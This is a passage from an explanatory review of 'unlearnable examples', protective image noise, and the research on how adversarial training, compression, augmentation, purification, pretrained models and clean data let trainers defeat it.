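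Error-minimizing noise prevented learning much better. Sample-wise noise left features only slightly better than random ones, and class-wise noise left them slightly worse. However, the results vary by network and dataset. In a vision transformer, random features gave 37.4% accuracy, while training on sample-wise noise raised this to 49.6% and class-wise noise to 44.9%. In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, both kinds left features worse than random. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, ResNet-18's features gave 16.1% after training on sample-wise noise, about twice the 8.1% from random features.

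Reweighting shows that useful features exist, but it wouldn't necessarily help a trainer. Someone with 5,000 clean pictures could train on those alone. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and it reached 68.8%, about the same as the best result in the table.

A better test of whether protected pictures are useful to a trainer is to add them to the clean ones. Liu and colleagues also did this, training on a dataset that was one-tenth clean and nine-tenths protected. Adding the protected pictures raised accuracy by about 11 points, to 80.4% with error-maximizing noise and 79.6% with autoregressive patterns. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy was 70.4%, a gain small enough to be chance, since two of their runs with another type of noise differed by about two points.

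A low test score is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing, and a score below chance is evidence that it has learned something. Liu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model trained on a mixture of clean and protected data should do no better than one trained on the clean part alone. In their experiment, error-minimizing noise comes close to meeting this standard, and error-maximizing noise clearly fails. Someone checking whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill faces the same problem, because a model that gives bad answers could lack the knowledge, or it could have the knowledge but fail at a final step that a little more training would fix.

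### What a certificate covers

All these results come from particular training runs, and a more skilful trainer might do better. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, tried to replace such tests with a guarantee. They call it certified learnability, and it puts an upper limit on the clean test accuracy of a defined set of models. The protector calculates it as follows:

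1. Train a surrogate on the protected data.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the surrogate, add random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and measure each copy's accuracy on clean test pictures.
3. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and take a high percentile as the limit, with a small margin for having tried only 1,000 copies.

The percentile comes from the formula

*q̄* = Φ( Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *η*/*σ* )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and *σ* is the size of the random noise on each parameter. The protector may first shift the surrogate's parameters in any direction by a total distance of up to *η*. Whatever the shift, a noisy copy of the shifted network stays within the limit with probability at least *q*. With *q* = 0.9, *σ* = 0.8 and *η* = 1, the formula gives the 99.4th percentile.

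Wang and colleagues also made their own unlearnable examples with class-wise error-minimizing noise, optimised against many randomly disturbed versions of the surrogate. At the settings above, the certified limit for these examples on CIFAR-10 was 13.43%. They report 14.33% for ordinary error-minimizing noise, but that figure includes an adjustment for differences between the surrogates. Without that adjustment, the limit is 13.39%, so the new examples have no advantage in the raw certificate at these settings.

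The guarantee mostly describes networks that random noise has heavily disturbed. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so random noise with *σ* = 0.8 moves it roughly 2,650 units from where it started, while the permitted shift is at most 1. A trainer doesn't choose parameters at random, and even among random draws, the guarantee allows up to one in ten to exceed the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested how tight the limit is by fine-tuning networks on clean pictures while restricting how far the parameters could move. For the surrogate for their own examples, fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training set raised accuracy only from 10.7% to 13.0%. Training on the test pictures themselves, which approximates the best possible result, gave 15.3%. The limit was much less reliable for the surrogate trained on ordinary error-minimizing noise, which reached nearly 60% and more than 85% under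 the same two procedures.

The surrogate for Wang and colleagues' own examples was trained to tolerate noise in its parameters, but the other surrogate was not. When they trained a ResNet-18 on their examples in the usual way, its accuracy started at 11.6% and recovered to 72.4% with the same fifth of the clean data. Training on the test pictures raised it to 99.6%. Most of the recovery happened within a distance of 1, the radius the certificate uses.

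Wang and colleagues argue that the certified set can include ordinary trained networks, because ten networks they trained separately had similar parameters. But the limit applies to networks drawn at random from around the surrogate, and an ordinary network can lie in that region without resembling a typical draw. They acknowledge that most real trainers may fall outside the guarantee, and they tested some who do. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on their provably unlearnable examples reached 85.03% accuracy, compared with 84.97% for one trained on clean data.

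## Why do adversarial training and augmentation break the protection?

Adversarial training was enough to undo Wang and colleagues' provably unlearnable examples, even though the trainer used no clean pictures. Researchers developed the method to make models withstand adversarial examples. It solves this problem:

min over *θ* of 𝔼 [ max over *δ* of *L*( *f*(*x′* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ], subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ*

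*x′* is a training picture that already contains the protector's noise, and *δ* is a second perturbation that the trainer adds. The limit *ρ* is the training radius. For each batch, the trainer takes several gradient steps on the pixels to find the perturbation that most raises the current network's loss, then updates the network's parameters on the perturbed pictures.

Suppose the network begins to recognise birds by a faint green tint that the protector has added. Removing the tint then raises the loss, so the inner maximisation in adversarial training removes it or swaps in the tint of another category. The tint soon stops predicting the label, so the network has to use other features, such as wings and beaks. These remain because changing each colour value by 8 on a scale of 255 can't erase them. The trainer doesn't need to know what the noise looks like, because the gradient shows which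 features the network relies on.

### Why the clean pictures stay within reach

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) turned this intuition into a theorem. It measures how far the protected data are from the clean data with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Each clean picture is paired with a protected picture of the same label, using the pairing that makes the largest change within any pair as small as possible. That largest change is the distance. If the protector leaves the labels alone and keeps the noise within *ε*, the distance is at most *ε*. The clean data therefore lie in a ball of radius *ε* around the protected data, which the trainer has.

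Now take any protected picture. Its clean original is somewhere within *ε* of it. A trainer who finds the worst loss anywhere within *ε* has therefore found a loss at least as high as the loss on the original. Averaging over all the pictures gives

clean loss ≤ adversarial loss on the protected data

for every model and every kind of noise within the limit. Adversarial training pushes down the right-hand side, and a model with a low adversarial loss must also have a low clean loss.

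The theorem applies only when the radius is at least as large as the noise, with both measured in the same way. A larger radius keeps the inequality true but makes it less informative, since the trainer is guarding against changes the protector never made. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the trainer can make the right-hand side small, or that a low loss on the training pictures will carry over to new ones.

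Tao and colleagues also analyzed a simple case with two categories. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average only +0.01 and −0.01. Every feature also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but thousands together are informative. The protector may shift each feature by 0.02. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it is enough to reverse the weak ones (from 0.01 to −0.01), which resembles error-maximizing noise, or to exaggerate them (from 0.01 to 0.03), which resembles error-minimizing noise.

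With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data is about 92% accurate on clean examples. The best classifier for the reversed data is only 50% accurate on them, and the best one for the exaggerated data is about 90% accurate. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 stops the classifier for the reversed data from using the weak features, which raises its accuracy to 84%. On the exaggerated data, it reduces the weight of those features, and accuracy returns to about 92%. Adversarial training also has a drawback, because the weak features it removes are useful on clean data, and accuracy without them is 84% rather than 92%.

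In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures with six kinds of noise, each limited to 8/255. Ordinary training gave between 9% and 61% accuracy, and adversarial training gave between 83% and 87%. Adversarial training on clean pictures gave 85%, so the noise had almost no effect beyond the nine or ten points by which adversarial training lowers accuracy anyway. The perturbations used in training have to be adversarial, since random ones of the same size raised accuracy by about two points at most for five of the six kinds of noise.

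### A small radius is usually enough

The original paper already showed this weakness. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training reached about 85% accuracy on their unlearnable CIFAR-10. They then tripled the noise limit from 8/255, which they treat as imperceptible, to 24/255 and kept the adversarial training radius at 8/255. Accuracy fell only to 79%.

In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) varied the radius in smaller steps. The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all noise limited to 8/255. A radius of zero means ordinary training. The last two columns are for a new kind of noise that Fu and colleagues designed to resist adversarial training.

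| Trainer's radius | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Robust, built for 2/255 | Robust, built for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 75.1% | 48.2% |

Adversarial training with a radius of only 1/255 restores accuracy to 92% on data protected by error-maximizing noise. Error-minimizing noise withstands a slightly larger radius but fails by 3/255. Both radii are well below the 8/255 that Tao and colleagues' theorem would require, probably because the trainer only has to make the shortcut less reliable than the real content of the picture, not erase it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that autoregressive patterns also fail when the radius is smaller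 than the noise.

Fowl and colleagues objected that adversarial training is too impractical on large datasets to be a realistic threat. They point out that on the full ImageNet, it cuts a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 48% even when the data are clean. That is a serious loss, but a trainer can reduce it by choosing a smaller radius. On Fu and colleagues' 100-category subset of ImageNet, error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 1.3%, and adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 restored it to 74.9%, about six points below the original. The extra computing is harder to avoid, since every step of the inner search needs another pass through the network.

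The protector can also make changes that fall outside the ball, where the theorem doesn't apply. A one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each picture by a large amount, so a trainer who perturbs every pixel slightly can't cancel it. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, found that adversarial training reached only 14.4% accuracy on this noise. Other protectors filter the whole picture, for example by blurring each category differently. The total change is again too large for the theorem, although a trainer who sharpens the pictures recovers much of the lost accuracy.

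### Noise built to survive adversarial training

Error-minimizing noise makes the loss low at the protected picture itself, but not at the points around it. Fu and colleagues saw this in their loss curves. As the radius grew, the training loss on protected pictures rose until it matched the loss on clean ones, so the network had as much to learn from either. They therefore looked for noise that would keep the loss low even after the trainer's perturbation:

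min over *θ* of 𝔼 [ min over *δᵘ* of max over *δᵃ* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δᵘ* + *δᵃ*; *θ*), *y* ) ], subject to ‖*δᵘ*‖ ≤ *ρᵤ* and ‖*δᵃ*‖ ≤ *ρₐ*

The maximisation simulates a trainer looking for the worst perturbation *δᵃ*. The inner minimisation adjusts the protective noise *δᵘ* so that even this worst case has a low loss, and the outer minimisation trains the surrogate on the result. Fu and colleagues call the resulting noise robust error-minimizing noise.

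The first version of Fu and colleagues' method offered no protection against adversarial training. With a radius of 4/255, the trained model reached 89.4% accuracy, because the random cropping and flipping in normal training had already spoiled the noise. Fu and colleagues fixed this by applying several random transformations to each picture at every step and averaging the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation. Accuracy then fell to 48.2%.

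This was an advance, but the protection fails if the trainer's radius *ρₐ* is at least as large as the protective noise's radius *ρᵤ*. The trainer can then choose *δᵃ* = −*δᵘ* and recover the original picture, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the clean picture. Fu and colleagues derive this and conclude that *ρᵤ* must be larger than *ρₐ*. They limited the noise to 8/255 and trained with radii of at most 4/255.

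The table suggests that protection weakens further above that radius. Noise built for 2/255 works well at 2/255 but mostly fails at 4/255, and noise built for 4/255 is already weakening at 4/255. Liu, Zhao and Larson later used different settings for adversarial training and got 83.0% with robust error-minimizing noise. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, got only 49.2% with the same type of noise, close to Fu and colleagues' figure. The 34-point difference most likely comes from the radius.

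Changing the network can also weaken the protection. In Fu and colleagues' tests at a radius of 4/255, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reached 81.5% on the robust noise, compared with 83.3% on clean data. VGG-16 reached 65% on the robust noise, and ResNet-50 stayed at 41%. Fu and colleagues think DenseNet-121's generally poor performance under adversarial training may partly explain its result, but it still gave a trainer a better result than any of the other networks.

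Other researchers have tried different objectives. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes noise that prevents adversarial training from making models resistant to adversarial examples, though ordinary accuracy stays at about 56%. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the protection from existing robust methods limited and proposes a min-max-min procedure whose outer two stages simulate a model training on the protected data.

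The best evidence that adversarial training isn't a complete remedy comes from *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Its method, called entangled features, adds noise that makes pictures from different categories share features. When the noise and the adversarial training radius were both 8/255, this lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.3 points, about seven times as much as earlier methods did. Discarding 83% of the training data would have had the same effect on accuracy.

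This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem. A low adversarial loss still guarantees a low clean loss, but entangled features make a low adversarial loss harder to reach. Even so, the model would keep most of its accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 normally gives about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a 13-point drop would leave about 72%.

### Compression and stronger augmentation

Huang and colleagues also tested four kinds of augmentation beyond the usual cropping and flipping. Cutout blanks out a square of the picture, Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and Fast AutoAugment applies a fixed set of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation. On sample-wise noise, Mixup gave the highest accuracy, 58.5%, followed by Fast AutoAugment at 42.7%. Cutout and CutMix stayed below 23%. On class-wise noise, none of the four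 exceeded 23%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the noise was fairly robust to augmentation, but it was less robust in another of their tests. To imitate users who protect their pictures separately, they gave each picture one of two sets of class-wise noise at random. A model trained with Fast AutoAugment then reached 56.2% accuracy, more than twice the figure for a single set.

Liu, Zhao and Larson showed that image processing much simpler than adversarial training can defeat unlearnable examples. For two years, researchers had generally believed that only adversarial training could. They tested 12 protection methods against three kinds of compression: converting pictures to grayscale, saving them as low-quality JPEG files, and reducing the number of colour levels. Using the most effective compression against each method brought CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 82% on average.

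Which image transformation best removes the noise depends on how the protector made it. A surrogate model that has trained only briefly, as in Huang and colleagues' method, tends to produce smooth patterns that differ between the red, green and blue channels. Grayscale conversion merges the channels, so much of the pattern cancels while the outline of an object, such as a bird, remains. A fully trained surrogate tends to produce fine-grained noise, which JPEG compression discards. Liu, Zhao and Larson also tried noise designed to withstand compression, but it did not reliably protect the data either.

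Compression loses real information along with the noise, so accuracy remains well below the 95% of ordinary clean training. Qin and colleagues did better with UEraser, which applies the logic of adversarial training to augmentation:

min over *θ* of 𝔼 [ max over *T* of *L*( *f*(*T*(*x′*); *θ*), *y* ) ]

*T* is now a random sequence of transformations. It distorts the picture with a fractal pattern, applies a standard augmentation such as a rotation, and shuffles the colour channels. The trainer makes five versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. A distorted or colour-shuffled picture of a bird differs from the original by far more than 8/255, but a person would still recognise the bird. Noise that stays within a small ball is unlikely to survive such changes.

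To save time, Qin and colleagues use five versions in the first part of training and one after that. A faster variant, UEraser-Lite, uses one throughout. They compared both with adversarial training and with the best of the three compression methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Hypocritical noise, in the third row, resembles error-minimizing noise but is made using a fully trained surrogate.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Best compression | UEraser-Lite | UEraser | Adversarial training |
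|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.2% | 78.1% (grayscale) | 90.8% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 33.1% | 80.8% (grayscale) | 85.5% | 91.0% | 49.2% |
| Hypocritical | 72.1% | 84.8% (JPEG) | 85.7% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Linearly separable patches | 15.0% | 82.7% (JPEG) | 84.9% | 85.1% | 80.2% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 12.0% | 84.7% (JPEG) | 92.1% | 93.2% | 81.3% |

UEraser nearly eliminates three of the five kinds. The coloured patches resist it best, perhaps because a flat patch eight pixels wide stays flat under moderate distortion. On clean data, UEraser reaches 93.7%, only about a point below ordinary training. Its main drawback is that the heavy distortion slows learning. Qin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, compared with 60 for Huang and colleagues. When Qin's team searched for the worst augmentation throughout training, accuracy on error-minimizing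 noise rose to 95.2%, slightly better than ordinary training on clean pictures.

### Projection and purification

Orthogonal projection exploits the linear separability that Yu and colleagues identified in most protective noise. The researchers who later found that autoregressive patterns lack this property also devised orthogonal projection for noise that has it. The trainer first fits a linear classifier to the protected pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the classifier has one weight per value for each of the ten categories. Class-wise noise adds the same pattern to every picture in a category, so the weights come to resemble the patterns.

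The trainer then finds ten perpendicular directions that together contain all the weights, writes them as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and replaces each picture *x′* with

*x′* − *QQ*ᵀ*x′*

This subtracts the part of each picture that lies along those directions, and a new network trains on the rest. The method often works better than adversarial training on class-wise noise and needs much less computation. It also removes real cues that a linear classifier can use, such as the blue background behind an aeroplane, but the pictures keep 3,062 of their 3,072 dimensions. It is poorly suited to sample-wise noise, which can spread over many more directions, and to autoregressive patterns, which a linear classifier mostly can't separate by class.

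Purification is meant to restore the original picture, whatever the noise looks like. One approach uses an autoencoder, a network that condenses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. If the code is short enough, the rebuilt picture keeps the main content and loses much of the noise. This is similar to JPEG compression, except that the network learns from data what to keep.

Another approach uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. The trainer adds enough random noise to drown out the protector's pattern, and the diffusion model then cleans the picture. The result looks like an ordinary picture because the model has learned from ordinary pictures. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, note that this is the most actively researched defence for image generators,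 but that it is slow and complex because the trainer has to process the entire dataset. The amount of random noise also matters, since too little leaves the protection in place and too much makes the diffusion model add details that weren't in the original picture.

*BridgePure* (2024) describes a more direct attack on publicly available protection tools. The trainer submits some unprotected pictures to the tool, gets back protected copies, and uses the pairs to teach a diffusion model to remove the protection. The model can then clean other people's protected pictures of a similar kind. Keeping the tool's code secret doesn't prevent this, and a public tool can hardly refuse to process pictures.

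### Newer protections and trainers who adapt

Much of the recent work concerns image generators, because artists want to stop others from copying their style. A user can teach a generator a new object or style from a few pictures by textual inversion, which trains a single new "word" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Protective noise for this setting usually raises the generator's loss.

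Styborski and colleagues found that this protection has little effect when a picture contains a lot of random noise. A diffusion model trains on pictures with varying amounts of noise, from none to so much that nothing of the picture remains. The protector's algorithm averages the loss over all these levels, but the gradient is close to zero at high levels, so the algorithm protects pictures almost only at the low and middle ones. The researchers measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 protected pictures and found that it was higher than normal at low and middle levels and unchanged at high ones.

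JPEG compression alone did not let textual inversion learn from the protected pictures. Styborski and colleagues combined it with training only at high noise levels and computing the loss only over the part of the picture that shows the object. Against six protections, this combination worked better than earlier defences and matched textual inversion on clean pictures.

A trainer can also change the task. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that models trained on pictures protected by current methods still performed well at semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel instead of one to the whole picture.

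The 2026 noises from Zhu and colleagues and from Liu, Chen and Zhang hold ordinary training close to chance on CIFAR-10, but low accuracy under ordinary training is a poor guide to how well a protection will hold up against adversarial training. In Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training reached about half the accuracy on data with error-minimizing noise that it reached on data with robust noise built for a radius of 4/255. Under adversarial training at that radius, only the robust noise still gave much protection.

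Li and colleagues describe the field as a cat-and-mouse game between protections and ways around them. The trainer has the advantage because they can apply each new method to pictures that the protector can no longer change. The trainer also doesn't have to know which protection is in use. With a small set of clean test pictures, which most trainers need anyway, they can see that accuracy has collapsed and compare remedies.

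In Qin and colleagues' table, a trainer who tried every method and kept the best would reach between 85% and 93% accuracy on all five kinds of noise. Someone who tested the same protections only with ordinary training would report between 12% and 72%. Wen and colleagues tested entangled features against adaptive and combined defences, which makes their result more credible than most. Their main result is a 13-point loss of accuracy, whereas the first unlearnable examples seemed to reduce accuracy to near-random levels.

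## What if the trainer has clean data, a pretrained model, or time to wait?

Adversarial training, compression and purification all take extra computing time or reduce accuracy. A trainer can often get past the protection without altering the noise. Some of the training data may be clean, the model may have learned a lot before it is trained on the protected pictures, or the trainer may keep the pictures until a better method appears.

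### Clean data from elsewhere

Coverage is the share of the relevant training data that carries the protection. Most experiments assume 100% coverage, although a real protector controls only their own data. Huang and colleagues tested lower coverage by adding sample-wise noise to a random share of CIFAR-10. For each share, they trained one ResNet-18 on all the images and another on only the clean ones.

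| Share protected | Trained on all the pictures | Trained on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | – |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Accuracy collapses when every picture carries noise, but when 80% of pictures do, it is only eight points below the result for clean data. Class-wise noise gives almost the same figures.

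Huang and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the noise. At 80% coverage, adding the 40,000 protected pictures to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by 2.55 points. Without the noise, the same pictures would have raised it by 10.65 points, so the noise removed about three-quarters of the benefit that an owner might want to withhold from the model.

But the trainer wanted a model that can classify pictures, and 10,000 clean pictures were enough for that. The middle column is the relevant one for keeping a capability out of a model, and there the noise makes little difference until it covers nearly all the training data. Liu and colleagues consider this a fundamental property of unlearnable examples.

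Random protection leaves some clean examples in every category. When Huang and colleagues protected every bird picture and nothing else, the model failed on birds, even though only a tenth of the dataset carried noise. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) repeats both kinds of test. Existing methods again lost much of their effect when only part of the data carried noise, while the paper's own noise cut accuracy on a fully protected category to nearly zero. So keeping a model from learning a particular skill depends on what share of the pictures that teach it carry noise.

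Those pictures are hard to identify, because related data can teach part of the same skill. In another test, Huang and colleagues added protected ship pictures to CIFAR-100, whose own 100 categories stayed clean. The finished model could not recognise ships, but early in training it had classified about 60% of clean ship pictures correctly. They suspect that ships share features with some of the clean categories.

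The face-verification test had the same problem on a larger scale, because the network learned enough about faces from photographs of the 10,525 unprotected people to compare photographs of the 50 protected people fairly well.

Stopping this required adding noise to every picture in the dataset. When Huang and colleagues did so, the area under the curve fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. This is the probability that the system rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair, so 0.5 is chance. Since clean pictures of about a quarter of the people are enough to train a good feature extractor, roughly three-quarters would have to protect their pictures before the trainer began to run short of clean data.

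Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make protected pictures harmful to a model that also has clean ones. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

𝔼 [ 1 − max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *x*) ]

Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that input *x* belongs to category *c*. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show birds and 30% show aeroplanes, even the best classifier gets 30% of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from similar pictures in the dataset, then shift each picture slightly so that the categories overlap more.

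In one experiment, half of the pictures in CIFAR-10 were protected. A model trained on only the clean half reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding pictures protected by an existing method raised this to 92.51%, while adding pictures with the new noise lowered it to 69.68%.

This is a much stronger effect than other methods achieve at partial coverage, but a trainer can recover the 91.16% by leaving out the protected half, which requires either a detector for the noise or a source of data they trust. The guarantee is also narrower than the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the altered data. But the trainer's model will be used on unaltered pictures, and noise in the training set can't make those any harder to classify in principle.

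### Models that already know something

Many trainers start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tune it on their own data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects unlearnable examples. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave them a new final layer for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, and fine-tuned every layer on fully protected pictures.

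The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures. After training on clean pictures, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% and the pretrained ResNet-50 86.48%. BAIT is the noise Li and colleagues designed for pretrained models.

| Noise | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.42% | 61.82% | 57.54% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18% | 74.46% | 85.06% |
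| Linearly separable patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 65.00% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% | 85.68% |
| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.25% | 23.17% | 71.42% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 14.82% |

The extra robustness of robust error-minimizing noise doesn't help against a pretrained model, and on ResNet-50 it lowers accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the size of the effect depends on how the trainer fine-tunes. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's pretrained ResNet-50 reached 30.8% accuracy on error-minimizing noise, about 27 points below Li and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50.

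The protected pictures are still much less useful than clean ones. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 67.57% accuracy after fine-tuning on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, higher than it reached on the whole dataset with error-minimizing noise.

A pretrained model and some clean data help the trainer more together than separately. With 80% of the pictures protected by error-minimizing noise, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 80.52% accuracy, compared with 73.88% when trained on the clean 20% alone. Adding the protected pictures therefore improved accuracy about two-thirds as much as adding clean ones would have. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, which trained the network from scratch, adding them improved accuracy only about a quarter as much as clean ones would have.

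To check that the pretrained layers were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced them with random ones, one layer at a time, until none were left. Accuracy on protected data fell steadily. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. When a network was trained from scratch on error-minimizing noise, its parameters hardly moved, as one would expect if the noise leaves little loss to reduce. The pretrained network's parameters moved about as far as they did on clean pictures, and accuracy on clean test pictures rose along with training accuracy.

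A likely reason is that the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn. A new network can't yet recognise a wing, so learning a faint pattern that predicts "bird" is the quickest way to lower the loss. A network pretrained on ImageNet already computes features that distinguish birds from lorries, so it only has to connect them to the labels.

### Noise made for pretrained models

BAIT stands for Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets. It tries to make the noise outweigh what the pretrained network sees in the picture:

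min over *δ* of 𝔼 [ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *δⱼ*; *θ*), *j* ) ], where *θ* minimises 𝔼 [ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*; *θ*), *i* ) ]

Here *xᵢ* is a picture from category *i*, *δᵢ* is the noise pattern for that category, and *j* is another category. The first part puts the dog pattern on a bird picture and adjusts the pattern until the network classifies the picture as "dog". The second part simulates the trainer by fine-tuning the network on bird pictures that carry the bird pattern and the label "bird".

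The protector releases correctly labeled pictures, each carrying the pattern for its category. The network learns to rely on these patterns, which clean test pictures lack.

Solving the two-level problem exactly would take too much computation, so the protector approximates it by copying the surrogate, training the copy for a single step on the current noise, and using the result to improve the patterns. The protector also changes the wrong category in three stages, starting with the one the network most easily confuses with the right one, then using random categories, and finishing with the least similar one. The first stage alone reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.68%, and all three reduced it to 14.40%.

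BAIT assumes that the protector controls the whole dataset. When only 90% of the pictures were protected, accuracy was 71.88%. In the main results, the protector's surrogate also shared the design and pretraining of the trainer's network. The noise still worked fairly well when Li and colleagues relaxed this assumption. A ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet reached 20.58% accuracy.

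The tests against trainers who adapt were limited. Li and colleagues tried Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, and none raised accuracy above 21.08%. JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting reached 10, the lowest they used. Accuracy then jumped to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean pictures compressed the same way.

Li and colleagues discount that result because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer doesn't need attractive pictures and could have recovered most of the accuracy with this ordinary tool. Li and colleagues did not report results for adversarial training, UEraser or orthogonal projection. Orthogonal projection seems an obvious one to try, because BAIT uses one pattern per category, the kind of noise it removes best.

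### Training only part of the model

A trainer can also leave most of a pretrained model unchanged. *A3* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt learning with CLIP-type models, which match pictures with written descriptions. Prompt learning keeps the networks fixed and uses a handful of pictures per category to train a few vectors that replace words in the description. On pictures with error-minimizing noise, an existing prompt-learning method averaged 65.47% across seven datasets. A3's method, which varies both the pictures and the prompts during training, averaged 82.43%.

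These scores are hard to interpret without a zero-shot baseline, the model's score before any training on the data in question. On Caltech-101, one of the seven datasets, the noise in the protected pictures caused ordinary prompt learning to make the model less accurate than it had been with no training. The trainer still had the original model, though, with all its capabilities.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, froze some layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained the rest. Freezing the early layers, which detect edges and textures, raised accuracy most. With the first two of its four blocks frozen, the network reached 79.27% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images with autoregressive patterns, compared with 13.91% for a network trained from scratch. With the last two blocks frozen, it reached only 12.41%. On images with error-minimizing noise,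 it reached 64.93% with the first two blocks frozen.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation semantic filtering. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in broad shapes and gradual changes of brightness, and pretrained early layers respond mainly to these. Protective noise is relatively stronger in fine detail. In a network trained from scratch, the early layers adapt to the noise and pass it on, and later layers amplify it. Frozen pretrained layers can't adapt, and the features they computed from a clean picture and its protected copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

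The researchers tested this by pretraining a network with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, which forces those layers to respond mainly to content. At the strongest setting, accuracy on error-minimizing noise rose to 80.57%.

A protector could fit the noise to a particular set of pretrained parameters. This cut accuracy to 28% when the trainer used those parameters, but accuracy was 45% or more when the trainer used others. Wang and colleagues' own noise doesn't rely on one set. It keeps the statistics of the early features close to those of natural pictures, so more of the noise gets through the filter. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers reached 32.96% accuracy when trained on data with this noise, the lowest among the eight methods they compared, which did not include BAIT. When the trainer used the strongest version of the special pretraining, accuracy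 rose to 55.29%.

### Pictures that can't be changed later

Trainers can download increasingly capable pretrained models, which helps them use pictures they already hold. In Li and colleagues' tests, vision transformers resisted protective noise better than older convolutional networks did. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues had argued more generally in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a user alters a picture only once, before posting it, but the alteration has to work against every model a company might ever train after scraping it.

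They describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, users post newly altered pictures, and the trainer may use everything collected so far. Suppose the trainer finds a method that overcomes all the protections used up to last year. The trainer can then use last year's pictures and ignore anything newer, because a model trained on photographs of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. A better protection released today therefore doesn't help.

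Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common description of the field as an arms race, in which each side can respond to the other. Once pictures have been collected, the trainer can try new methods on them, but the people who protected them can no longer change them.

They tested the argument on two versions of Fawkes and on LowKey, using more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity protected all their online pictures. The system turned every picture into features and identified a new photograph by finding the picture with the closest features. A higher error rate on that celebrity meant better protection.

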